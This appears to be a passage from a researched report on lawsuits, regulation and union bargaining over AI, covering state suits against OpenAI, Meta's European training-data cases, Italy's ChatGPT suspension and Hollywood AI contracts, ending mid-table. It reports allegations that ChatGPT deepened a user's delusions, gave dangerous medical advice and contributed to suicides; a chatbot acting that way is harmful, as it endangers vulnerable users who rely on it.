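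The states' main claim is that OpenAI misled the public, and parents in particular, by calling ChatGPT safe. They cite ChatGPT's 12+ and 13+ age ratings, OpenAI's non-profit origins and its unfulfilled promise to spend more of its computing power on safety research. They also accuse OpenAI of designing the chatbot to build dependency and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Besides suicide, their examples of harm include violence, delusions, dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

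A deception claim avoids much of what makes the families' cases difficult. A state can generally win by showing that the company misled consumers, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. It also matters less whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. But a victory might produce a weak rule, because a company could comply by promising less instead of making its product safer.

The states have therefore asked for more than honest advertising. The News International's *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety and mental health* (2026) reported that they want civil penalties, compulsory safeguards for young users, and a ban on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can guarantee that they stay aligned with human values. No developer can currently give such a guarantee, so the last request amounts to asking a state court to halt a line of research. That order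 would be remarkable in a consumer case, but it concerns a risk that almost everyone shares and for which no single family could sue.

Sharing lawyers lets states with small legal departments bring a case that each might have struggled to staff alone. States that hire private firms often pay them a share of the money recovered, as many did in the tobacco litigation of the 1990s. If the eight states have made similar arrangements, the firms will have more to gain from penalties than from safeguards, because an order to change a chatbot brings in no money. The attorneys general can correct for this, since they decide whether to accept a settlement.

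The states had a recent model in the social media litigation. Thousands of individuals and the attorneys general of dozens of states had sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and its rivals, alleging that their products harmed young users. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) describes verdicts against prominent social media companies in New Mexico and California in March 2026. Meta settled in August. Bernard and Hendrix think the settlement may only have made the states more eager to sue, and they found many of the same claims in the October suits, including manipulative design, false assurances to parents and misuse of children's data.

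Meta agreed to terms after juries had shown what a trial could cost, but OpenAI has not yet faced a jury over a chatbot's effect on a user. The states therefore have a tested argument against OpenAI, but the threat of a costly verdict is less certain. Character.AI and Google settled before facing a jury, and *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety* (Miller, 2026) contrasts that choice with the social media companies' decision to fight.

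### What the companies changed

The main changes to the two companies' chatbots came soon after suits, but a court has required very little.

| Date | Change | What came before it | Required by a court or a public settlement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces a pop-up directing users who mention self-harm to a crisis line | Garcia's suit | No |
| September 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT | The Raines' suit | No |
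| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | Conway's ruling and more families' suits | No |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins estimating which ChatGPT users are under 18 | Seven more suits; California's companion chatbot law | No |
| February 2026 | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Suits blaming that model | No |
| April 2026 | OpenAI must keep one man's account locked | His former girlfriend's suit | Yes, temporarily |

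The crisis line in the United States is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which anyone there can call or text on 988.

The only court order on the list protected one woman, who said her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and would do so again. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

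The companies describe the other changes as their own decisions. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve and said its priority was to keep ChatGPT from making "a hard moment worse". It said it withdrew GPT-4o because very few people still chose the model. Character.AI acknowledged that people had raised questions about how teenagers should use the technology. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* reported that the families' lawyer, Matthew Bergman, said that in 30 years of litigation he had not seen another company take responsibility in this way.

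The lawsuits very likely had an effect. OpenAI published its post about self-harm on the day the Raines sued, and the post is difficult to explain without their suit. But companies also faced pressure from the families' statements to journalists and Congress, and from California's legislature, which was writing its companion chatbot law during the same months. That law requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. It also lets injured people sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. Later families will therefore have a right to sue that is closer to the one the Illinois act gave Clearview's opponents.

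Character.AI went further than this law by ending open-ended chats for minors. A voluntary change can go beyond anything a court would order, and it takes effect much sooner, but the company can withdraw it. Neither Character.AI nor OpenAI has made parents a public commitment comparable to the court-approved agreement on Anthropic's lyric filters.

Companies also have to consider that plaintiffs may cite later improvements against them, as the music publishers did with Anthropic's filters. Federal courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective, so that companies are not punished for fixing a danger. California's courts have allowed such evidence in strict liability cases, which gives OpenAI another reason to insist that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product.

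### Whose harms are missing

The suits also involve adults and survivors. Six of the eight users in the first petition were adults, and three of the eight were alive. Later plaintiffs include a California man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT deepened his delusions (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*) and a Florida pastor who says ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care before a pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

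But the companies' changes mostly protect minors. Parental controls, age estimates and Character.AI's ban would not have helped a 48-year-old. The withdrawal of GPT-4o helped adults too, though its successors may have their own faults. Protecting teenagers is easier to defend politically and affects fewer paying customers. It is also easier to design, because a company can set a clear age limit, whereas a vulnerable adult may look like any other user.

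People outside the United States can sue, but they have to reach an American court. A Canadian mother sued OpenAI in California in 2026 over her daughter's death (Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). So did the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy, over advice about her medication (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, lost his 15-year-old son Mathias in April 2026 and described to KQED the conversations he blames for the death (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*). According to The San Francisco Focal, the family waited three months for information from the Lebanese police inquiry and then found lawyers in the United States, including the head of Tech Justice Law. A family that never sees the conversations, or speaks no English, is much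 less likely to find American lawyers.

Smaller harms are the hardest to bring to court. Someone who followed bad tax advice, or who gradually stopped seeing friends, has too little at stake to interest a contingency-fee lawyer. A class action would be difficult to certify because every conversation is different. Only states have sued over harms of this kind, and their suits are at an early stage.

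Other users have opposing interests. Some teenagers found the chatbots a comfort, and adults may have to reveal their age or lose a model they liked because of someone else's lawsuit. Conway let Character.AI assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' speech. Like OpenAI in the dispute over ChatGPT logs, the company argued for users when their interests matched its own. It stopped when it settled, and by then its ban on open-ended chats for teenagers had taken effect.

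## Europeans' posts as training data: regulators and consumer groups against Meta and OpenAI

Families sued over chatbots before public officials acted, but regulators and consumer associations led the challenge when Meta and OpenAI trained models on Europeans' personal data. They didn't need an injured client or a share of any damages, because their job is to act for the public. They won delays, clearer notices and an opt-out form, but developers can still train on people's posts without asking first.

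### Meta's plan and the pause

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission that it planned to train its Llama models on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of adult users in Europe. Under the GDPR, a company answers mainly to the regulator of the country where it has its main European establishment, which for Meta is Ireland. In June Meta told users that training would start on the 26th. They could object, but the form was so hard to find that media outlets published step-by-step guides to it, as the law professor Paulina Jo Pesch (2025) recounts in *AI hot mess*.

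On 6 June 2024 noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, complained to regulators in 11 countries and asked them to use an urgent procedure. noyb (2024) objected that Meta planned to train AI on years of personal posts and should have asked for consent. Eight days later the Irish regulator welcomed Meta's decision to pause the plan. *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta’s AI training model* (Privacy Laws & Business) credits the pause to the Irish regulator, with support from its counterpart in Hamburg.

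The Irish regulator then asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, for an opinion on AI training. In its December 2024 opinion, the board set general criteria and accepted that a developer might lawfully train on personal data without consent. Meta revised its plan, the regulators commented again, and on 14 April 2025 Meta announced that training would begin on 27 May, eleven months after the original date.

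The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists what Meta changed in the meantime. Meta notified all users, simplified the objection form and made it work inside the apps in every European country. It gave people longer to decide and told them how to make all their old posts private at once. It also added filters and "de-identification", which removes some identifying details from the data. These changes made it easier to refuse or reduced the risk to people who did not, but Meta could still use the posts of anyone who did nothing.

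### Legitimate interest

The GDPR requires a company to have a legal ground for using personal data. Consent is one ground, and silence does not count as consent. Meta relied on another, "legitimate interest", which lets a company use data without consent if it passes a three-part test. The company must have a genuine and lawful interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the interests or rights of the people whose data it uses must not outweigh its own interest. People generally have a right to object to such use.

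Schrems argued that the EU's highest court had already rejected this ground for Meta's advertising. Meta replied that its approach complied with privacy law and matched what Google and OpenAI were doing in Europe, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU*. In June 2024 the Hamburg Data Protection Authority (2024) told users that regulators were still working out whether Meta needed explicit consent.

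### The Cologne ruling

On 12 May 2025 the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop the training. The court heard the case on 22 May and refused the order the next day. Because the proceedings were urgent, the judges carried out only a provisional review and could not refer questions to the EU's highest court.

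The Higher Regional Court of Cologne readily accepted that Meta met the first part of the test. A commercial aim can be a legitimate interest, and Meta had described a specific aim, to build an assistant adapted to regional habits and ways of speaking. The association suggested that Meta didn't need the posts because it could train on anonymised or artificial data, or only on people's conversations with its AI. The judges found no reliable alternative in the time they had. They also refused to make Meta justify its use of every post, because no developer could do that.

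Most of the argument concerned the balance of interests. The judges asked what people could reasonably have expected when they posted, and how badly the training would affect them. Their answers differed by whose data it was:

| Whose data | Why the court allowed the training | How the person could keep it out |
|---|---|---|
| Adults' own public posts from 26 June 2024 | Meta had announced its plan, so they had to expect it | Object, or make the posts private |
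| Adults' own earlier public posts | They could not have expected it, but they could still refuse | Object, or make the posts private |
| People who appear in someone else's public posts | The court thought the intrusion slight | Only if the account holder acts |
| People who appear in the posts of schools, clubs or companies | The same | Only if the institution stops making the posts public |

Meta pointed out that other AI companies also scrape the web, an argument that would have helped every developer had it succeeded. The court rejected it, holding that an industry's possibly abusive habits do not determine what users should expect. But the court also gave weight to the EU's declared aim of leading the world in trustworthy AI, which it thought a ban on such training would hinder.

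Sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or politics, was a harder issue because the GDPR bans its use except on a short list of grounds, and legitimate interest is not on the list. The judges accepted that Meta's training data would contain such information. An exception covers facts that people have plainly made public about themselves, such as a diagnosis a woman announces in a public post, but not a diagnosis her sister announces for her. The court held that even in the sister's case, the ban would apply only after the woman asked Meta to remove the information. It based this on a 2019 ruling on search engines, and added that the EU's highest court might have to consider the point in full proceedings.

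The analogy is weak in that a person can search for their own name and find the link they want removed, but can't search a training set. The judges also recognised that a developer can remove data from a trained model only to a limited extent. Meta told them it would leave such data out of later training, so that the information would fade.

The association's other claim concerned the Digital Markets Act, which bars the largest platforms from combining personal data from their different services without consent. The judges held that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set was not "combining" them, because Meta did not link a person's accounts on the two services.

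The law firm Freshfields (2025) found the ruling convincing, but Pesch thinks it is fundamentally flawed. She spoke to two people who attended the hearing, one of them on the association's side. They told her that the judges had said Meta's plan would clearly breach the Digital Markets Act and had suggested that Meta wait two or three months or use only one platform's data. According to them, the judges then decided the opposite. Pesch also criticises the weight the judges gave to the Irish regulator's statement, a single page that cited no provision of the GDPR and came out the night before the hearing.

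Her criticism of the statement is stronger than her suspicion that the judges were pressured, since judges are free to change their minds after a hearing. The timing still favoured Meta, which had been discussing its plan with the Irish regulator for 14 months. The association had four weeks between Meta's announcement and its own application, and the judges had 11 days. Galanter listed knowing the people who run the institutions as one of the repeat player's advantages.

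### One case too late and another not yet filed

The Hamburg regulator had planned to stop the training for German users for at least three months, according to Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025). After the Cologne ruling, it dropped the plan for the sake of a consistent European position. Training began on 27 May.

A month later a Dutch consumer foundation, SOMI, asked another German court, the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein, to stop the training under way. The court dismissed the request on 12 August 2025 because SOMI had known of Meta's plans since April and had applied 74 days after the announcement, too late for an urgent order. Yet the court papers indicated that the training had probably broken EU privacy law, as Tar (2025) reported in *Meta sees German injunction bid over AI training rejected in privacy case*. Meta denied any breach. The judges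 were more sympathetic on the law than those who had heard the Cologne association's request, which was made in time but failed on a provisional view of the law.

SOMI went back to court in February 2026 with a collective claim for damages on behalf of users in Germany, according to MLex's *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design* (2026). SOMI also wants better safeguards for minors and for adults whose data Meta used. A full hearing gives judges more time than an urgent hearing and lets them consult the EU's highest court.

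noyb sent Meta a formal warning in May 2025 and said that damages "could reach billions". In November 2026 its public register of collective actions still listed the injunction against Meta as "Planned".

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT, and the fine that did not last

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, moved faster against OpenAI. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante opened an investigation on its own initiative after reading press reports, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), so nobody had to complain or prove a loss. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

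About a month later the Garante let the service return. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI had agreed to make its privacy policy easier to find and to give people in the EU a new form for refusing the use of their data in training. This was more than a year before Meta announced its own plan to European users. The norm of training first and accepting objections therefore comes partly from a regulator that wanted more than OpenAI had been offering.

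After further investigation, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024 and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. It found that OpenAI had not properly informed users and had trained ChatGPT on their data "without having an adequate legal basis", as Nairametrics reported in *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024). It also accused the company of failing to report the March 2023 breach.

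The Court of Rome (2026) suspended the Garante's decision against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, striking out both the fine and the campaign. The court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains, drawing on an analysis by the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when the Garante stepped in, so any national regulator could act against it. OpenAI later made an Irish company responsible for its European users.

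Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026) lists the result among the law firm's successes. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) comes close to agreeing on the practical effect, calling the Garante's procedural loss as good as a defeat on the merits. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the Garante's decision, which the regulator has removed from its website for now, as the only final one of its kind in Europe.

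The quick, temporary suspension therefore achieved more than the fine. It cut OpenAI off from its Italian users, and the company could get them back only by changing its service. The fine came after 20 months, and OpenAI could contest it while continuing to operate. Regulators had been unable to collect their fines from Clearview because it had no European office. OpenAI did have one, in Ireland, but the Irish regulator had not imposed the fine.

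### The Representative Actions Directive

Associations like the one in Cologne can sue because European law allows them to act for consumers who have not hired them. Rijo (2026, *Explaining collective redress*) calls this collective redress. The Representative Actions Directive of 2020, which took effect in June 2023, requires every EU country to allow such suits.

Only "qualified entities", which governments designate, may sue under the directive. Most are consumer organisations, though public bodies can qualify too. To bring cases in other member states, an organisation must be non-profit and independent of business interests, and must have worked publicly to protect consumers for at least a year. An American law firm can find three authors and file a class action, but under the directive a law firm can only act for an existing entity that has its own reasons for suing.

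An entity can ask for an injunction or for redress, which usually means money. It can seek an injunction without any consumer's permission and without showing that anyone suffered a loss. For redress, each country decides whether consumers must opt in or are included unless they opt out. Germany requires people to sign up, while Dutch law normally includes Dutch residents by default. Consumers who live in another country must always opt in, so no association can automatically represent all of Meta's European users in a claim for damages the way the three writers represented the book owners in the Anthropic case.

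Where national law allows outside investors to fund such cases, the directive also bars them from steering the litigation or financing a suit against their own competitor. German law caps a funder's share at 10% of what the company pays, whereas the lawyers in the Clearview case were to receive 39.1%.

A German Federal Court of Justice ruling on a leak of Facebook users' data gives some indication of what a claim might be worth. The court considered €100 suitable compensation for "mere loss of control", according to *Following BGH ruling on Facebook data leak* (2024) by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. vzbv then started a collective action that people can join for free. If a court awarded the same sum for AI training and 100,000 people signed up, Meta would owe €10 million, of which a funder could take at most €1 million. The case might run for years, and Meta could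 appeal every point.

Separate suits against Meta over other uses of personal data have sometimes won more money, though unpredictably. The lawyer Max Baumeister told heise online, in *German-Austrian attack on Meta's business model*, that his clients had won around 700 of about 2,000 first-instance rulings, with awards from €100 to €10,000. Meta and Baumeister each appealed practically every judgment they lost.

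Associations have so far made little use of collective actions against AI developers. The main examples are the German cases against Meta, two of which sought urgent orders and failed. noyb, which is authorised to sue in both Austria and Ireland, filed its first listed action in June 2026 against an Austrian credit-scoring company. Taylor Wessing (2026) expects owners of copyrighted training data might also pool their claims in the Netherlands, where the anti-piracy group BREIN already sues on behalf of many rightsholders. Copyright owners had such organisations long before Facebook's users did, and one of them, GEMA, did not need the directive to sue over song lyrics.

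### Whom the objection form suits

A right to object mostly suits the developer, because most people leave settings as they find them. Arab News' *Meta faces row over plan to use European data for AI* reports that Schrems put the number of Meta's European users at about 400 million and thought that consent from 10% of them would be enough to train a model. If a tenth of them responded to any notice Meta sent, Meta could use the posts of at most 40 million people if it had to ask first. Since it only has to accept objections, it could use the posts of 360 million.

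It is unclear how many people objected. The Irish regulator promised to monitor the form and told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards worked, but the regulator's May statement included no count of objections. Without a count, outsiders cannot check the Cologne judges' prediction that the form would work in practice.

Euronews (2025) reported that regulators in Belgium, the Netherlands and Hamburg had told users to object if they did not want Meta to use their posts. Iceland's government warned in *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence* (Ísland.is) that content might otherwise enter a training set and be impossible to remove. Meta's objection form works best for adults who have an account, read the notices and objected before 27 May 2025. People who object after that date can keep their data out of future training only.

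People without accounts must object through a separate form that asks for more detail and supporting documents, according to the Hamburg Data Protection Authority (2025). Even users who have objected cannot keep what others post about them out of the training data. Pesch adds that Meta may train on a private message if anyone in the chat shares it with Meta's AI. Meta excludes minors' accounts, but not necessarily photographs of children that a parent or kindergarten has posted publicly.

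There are still reasonable arguments for the arrangement. The posts were already public, and search engines could find them. Meta says it needs European posts so that its AI reflects Europeans' languages, culture and history, and this would also benefit people who never read a privacy notice. Asking first might produce a model that mostly reflects the people who readily consent. Pesch, one of the ruling's harshest critics, concedes that Meta gave its users more say than its rivals did. Many users of X, for example, learned that its owner was training on their posts only when somebody else's post about it went viral.

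These arguments persuaded privacy regulators, though not all of them. In *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training*, Malta's regulator, the IDPC, doubted that people who shared posts with friends had meant them to be used this way. A public body has to weigh interests that a private plaintiff can ignore, and European regulators also hear from governments that want an AI industry. The U.S. federal government had sided with OpenAI in New York for a similar reason.

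Public enforcement reached people whom the American copyright cases left out. Every adult with an account got the form, whether or not they had registered a copyright, hired a lawyer or lost money. But nobody was paid, and Meta still didn't need anyone's permission. The associations' lack of funds doesn't fully explain the weak rule, since the regulators had lawyers and legal powers and chose to negotiate. Meta's resources mattered more in the negotiation, where it could revise its plan, wait eleven months and come back.

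Governments may now write the rule into law. In September 2026 noyb published a leaked proposal from Ireland, which was chairing negotiations among the member states. In *AI*, noyb calls the proposal "digital expropriation" because it believes the proposal would put AI companies' interest in profit ahead of Europeans' fundamental rights. If the member states and the European Parliament adopted such a rule, noyb's planned case against Meta would lose much of its legal basis before any court heard it.

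## Screenwriters and actors: bargaining over AI without a lawsuit

American screenwriters and actors had unions, so they could refuse their employers together, unlike Facebook's users, who could refuse Meta's plans only individually, through a form. In 2023 they went on strike for months until the studios accepted rules on AI. They did not have to register a copyright or persuade a judge to certify a class. The rules are unusually detailed, but the companies that build the models never signed them.

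### Rules for AI-written scripts

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) negotiates its main contract with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios and streaming services. The 2023 talks began when ChatGPT was a few months old. Writers had watched its release with "grim anticipation", according to Written By, the guild's magazine. McGuireWoods reports that the guild demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts or serve as source material for them, and that nobody train AI on scripts written under the contract. The writers also wanted better pay, and they struck for 148 days, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023).

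The contract that ended the strike has a new Article 72 on AI (WGA 2023), mainly to protect writers' pay. Studios pay less for a rewrite than for a new screenplay, and a writer who rewrites a script may have to share the credit, which later payments depend on. Without the article, a studio could have generated a rough screenplay with ChatGPT and hired a writer to fix it at the lower rate.

Under Article 72, a studio that gives a writer an AI-generated draft must tell the writer that it came from AI. The studio must pay at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the supplement for a writer who starts with no assigned material. The AI draft doesn't affect the writer's credit. If the studio later hires someone to revise the first writer's version, it can pay the rewrite rate, because a human wrote that version. Studios may not require writers to use a program such as ChatGPT to write scripts,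 and writers need the studio's consent to use one.

The studios had their own reason to agree, because American copyright requires a human author and a studio would struggle to stop others from copying a script written entirely by AI. Article 72 lets studios reject a writer's use of AI if it might endanger the copyright. But it prohibits studios from filming an entirely AI-written script only if they do so to evade the rules on pay and credit.

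### Consent and pay for digital replicas

SAG-AFTRA, the union for screen actors and other performers, went on strike for 118 days beginning in July 2023. The screenwriters were also on strike for more than two months of that time. The actors' main AI issue was the digital replica, a computer-made copy of a performer's likeness or voice that can be used in scenes the performer never acted.

SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023) sets out the terms for making and using an actor's digital replica. A producer must give the actor 48 hours' notice before the session that creates the replica and get the actor's consent, signed separately. If the replica performs scenes that the actor would otherwise have acted, the producer estimates how many days they would have taken and generally pays the actor's daily rate for each. An actor on $1,500 a day whose replica did three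 days' work would receive $4,500. To use the replica in another film, the producer usually needs new consent and must bargain over the price.

Producers must also get consent to use a replica of someone they have not hired, with exceptions for satire, biography and other uses that the First Amendment protects. Members approved these terms with 78.33% of the vote, DLA Piper reports.

Consent protects a star better than a newcomer, who may fear that the part will go to someone more willing to sign. The union returned to this problem in 2026, and producers now need an "articulable business reason" to ask for a scan, though they do not have to volunteer that reason.

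SAG-AFTRA also represents video game performers, who work under a separate contract and held their own strike from July 2024 to June 2025. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the strike temporarily halted much of game development. AI was reportedly the main obstacle to a deal, according to PC Gamer's *The videogame voice actors' strike officially ends as performers ratify agreement*. More than 95% of voting members approved the final agreement.

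The game agreement also requires written consent before a company creates or uses a replica, with limited exceptions. It sets minimum pay for replicas, including those that generate speech during play, such as a character that answers players through a chatbot (International Screenwriters' Association's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Interactive Media Agreement After 320-Day Video Game Strike*). According to a legal summary on Mondaq, these duties depend largely on whether the output is "objectively identifiable" as a particular performer. A voice blended from a hundred actors' recordings would probably not qualify if nobody could recognise any of them.

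### The 2026 contracts

In 2026 the Hollywood writers' and actors' unions both reached agreements without a strike. The writers reached theirs in about three weeks, which Fortune (2026) called a surprise. The actors bargained from 9 February to 15 March and again from 27 April to 2 May, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). Both contracts last four years instead of the usual three.

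The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) shows that the actors' new terms mostly fix problems in the old ones. Producers can now build a replica from ordinary film footage, so the contract confirms that actors have the same rights whether or not they have been scanned. The 2023 contract let producers alter a performance without further consent if it stayed as "scripted". The new contract specifies that this means a script the actor had received by the day of the performance, not one written later.

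Another change bars producers from using an actor's replica during a strike if that use requires the actor's consent. A strike would put much less pressure on a studio that could keep filming with replicas. Game performers had won a similar right in 2025, to suspend their consent to new AI material while on strike.

The contract also restricts "synthetics", AI-generated performers who look human but resemble no identifiable person. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* gives Tilly Norwood as an example. Producers have agreed that they do not intend to cast a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. Because a replica can count as human performance under this test, the synthetic must add something the producer couldn't get by paying a real actor for a replica. The union can take a breach to arbitration, and damages may exceed what a human would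 have earned in the role. The test is vague, and a producer might argue that lower cost counts as value, so how much the test restricts producers will depend on the arbitrators.

The actors approved the deal with 91.4% of the vote, Screen Daily reported.

### Why the studios agreed

US labour law requires an employer to bargain in good faith with a union that represents its workers. The employer doesn't have to accept the union's proposals, but it can't refuse to discuss pay and working conditions, and it must give the union the information it needs to enforce the contract. Midjourney has no such duty to an illustrator, so it can ignore her letters unless she sues.

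The unions could also stop production, because studios need new films and series and few experienced writers or actors would cross a picket line. But the strikes were expensive for the strikers too. A comedy-variety writer in steady work at the 2026 minimum of $5,490 a week would lose about $116,000 in a strike as long as the writers' in 2023. That is less than the roughly $177,000 an author might spend suing Anthropic individually, but every striker loses pay and none can recover it in damages.

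Olson thought large unions needed compulsory membership and picket lines to stop workers from free riding. Once established, a union is a repeat player that renegotiates every few years and raises what went wrong under the last contract, which is how the actors came to revise the meaning of "scripted".

Such a union also bargains over many other things. The writers' priority in 2026 was their health fund, which the WGA expects to receive at least $321 million in additional contributions under the new contract, $280 million of it new money from the companies. A union may have to give up a stronger AI rule to get better health insurance, a trade-off that doesn't arise in a lawsuit that is only about AI.

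### Scripts as training data

The unions made the least progress on training:

| Agreement | Strike | What studios owe over AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, 2023 | 148 days | Nothing specific; both sides reserve their rights |
| Actors, 2023 | 118 days | Regular meetings to discuss payment, "if any" |
| Writers, 2026 | None | Written notice of certain licences, and a meeting on request |
| Actors, 2026 | None | The same |

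The guild had asked in 2023 for a ban on training. The contract leaves the question open, as the law firm Perkins Coie points out, and only preserves writers' right to argue that training breaches the contract or the law.

The 2026 clause applies when a studio licenses scripts, for payment, to an unaffiliated company to train a commercial AI system open to the public (WGA, 2026). The studio must notify the guild and, if asked, discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. The guild cannot veto the licence or insist on a share. The session musicians' union reads an older clause in its own contract as requiring record labels to negotiate payment for any new use, which would be much stronger. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* judged that licensing scripts for training would become only "slightly more onerous".

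The wording also leaves gaps. The contract binds Amazon Studios, whose parent develops AI models. If Amazon Studios gave scripts to another part of Amazon, the clause would not require notice, because the recipient would be an affiliate. It also would not require notice if a studio trained a private tool for its own staff.

Even a complete ban would have controlled only what studios do with their scripts, so a developer that had copied the scripts from the internet could have kept using them.

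### Trying to reach the developers

The unions have little leverage over AI developers. OpenAI does not employ screenwriters to write films, so it has no duty to bargain with their guild, and a strike would not interrupt its work. American law also generally forbids unions from striking one company to pressure another.

Most screenwriters can't sue for infringement either, because the studios own the copyright in their scripts. In December 2024 the guild therefore wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney, Netflix and Sony, urging them to act. It complained that the studios "have done nothing to stop this theft", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Writers Guild demands studios stop tech companies from training AI* (2024). The A.V. Club's *Writers Guild demands studios start suing tech companies for AI plagiarism* quotes the guild's legal argument. Some writers of original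 television work keep certain rights in it, which the studios hold in trust. The guild maintained that these include the right to license the work for AI training, and that a trustee must defend what it holds.

Six months later Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, but over their characters, not scripts, and there is little evidence that the letter prompted the suit. If the studios win damages, the 2026 clause would not require them to tell the guild, because damages are not a licence.

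State legislatures gave performers further protections. A 2024 California law invalidates a contract clause that lets a company replace a performer's work with a replica if the clause does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union in the negotiation. The 2023 actors' contract has almost the same requirement for a specific description, so the law extends part of what the strikers won to people outside the union. A Tennessee law, supported by SAG-AFTRA and the music industry, lets people sue anyone who distributes software whose primary purpose is to imitate a person's voice or likeness without permission. This covers the maker of a voice-cloning app, but the developer of a general model can argue that its product has many other purposes.

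SAG-AFTRA has also backed the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that would give everyone a right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. The 2024 version lapsed without becoming law, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. The writers' guild has concentrated on bills that would make developers disclose their training data. One it endorsed in 2024 also lapsed.

Public pressure has worked at least once. In October 2025 the actor Bryan Cranston complained to SAG-AFTRA that OpenAI's video generator, Sora 2, had produced his voice and likeness without permission. In a joint statement with Cranston, the union and talent agencies, OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. The union had neither a contract with OpenAI nor a lawsuit against it. But Cranston is famous, and a company can more easily withdraw a change made under public pressure than one written into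 a contract.

The unions now also support other plaintiffs in the copyright cases. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* lists briefs for Thomson Reuters against Ross and, in October 2026, for The New York Times against OpenAI. If Judge Stein rules against OpenAI on fair use, the studios will have a stronger claim over scripts, but most writers will still depend on the studios to bring it.

### Those the contracts leave out

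The screenwriter John August credited the 2023 terms to a strong union and a strike of nearly five months, and added that most American writers and artists have no union. Many could not easily form one, because the duty to bargain protects employees, and freelancers who agree on prices may violate antitrust law. The game agreement covers nine companies, according to TRT World, so a voice actor working for a developer that has signed no union contract gets none of its protections.

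A rule can help or hurt workers abroad who had no part in making it. Voice actors in Germany and Spain earn a living by dubbing American films. For films that start shooting in July 2027 or later, a studio will need the original actor's consent to have a digital replica speak the lines in another language. A dubbing actor may keep the job if the original actor refuses, but has no say in that decision.

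The closest comparison is with the book authors who sued Anthropic. They could not strike against the company, and their settlement brought them money but no say over how anyone uses AI in future. Screenwriters do have a say in how their employers use AI, but they have received no comparable payment from a developer. A television writer with a novel on the Anthropic settlement list could claim for the novel but would get nothing for ten years of scripts, because the studios own them.

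## How typical the cases are: what surveys of court records show

The disputes over books, news, songs, faces and chatbots are among the best known in AI, but well-known lawsuits are often unusual. Ordinary court records are a better guide to who sues and over what. *Visible to the Court*, the study of AI in federal court opinions, counts these records.

### Who sues over AI

On 25 April 2026 the researchers searched GovInfo, the US government's archive of federal court opinions, and found 727 opinions that used the term "artificial intelligence" in their first ten pages. One researcher read them all and discarded 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, which left 559.

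The team developed its categories by hand, in five rounds of ten opinions, then had OpenAI's GPT-5 label the rest. Two people checked 50 of the results. Agreement scored 0.86 for the topic and 0.94 for the parties and the type of AI system, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. These scores are high, but a random 50 would include only about two opinions on discrimination, so the check hardly tests the rarer categories.

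In 217 of the opinions, AI was only a tool that somebody had used in the case, often to write a court filing. The other 342 concern disputes about AI itself:

| Party | Opinions as plaintiff | Opinions as defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 150 (43.9%) | 43 (12.6%) |
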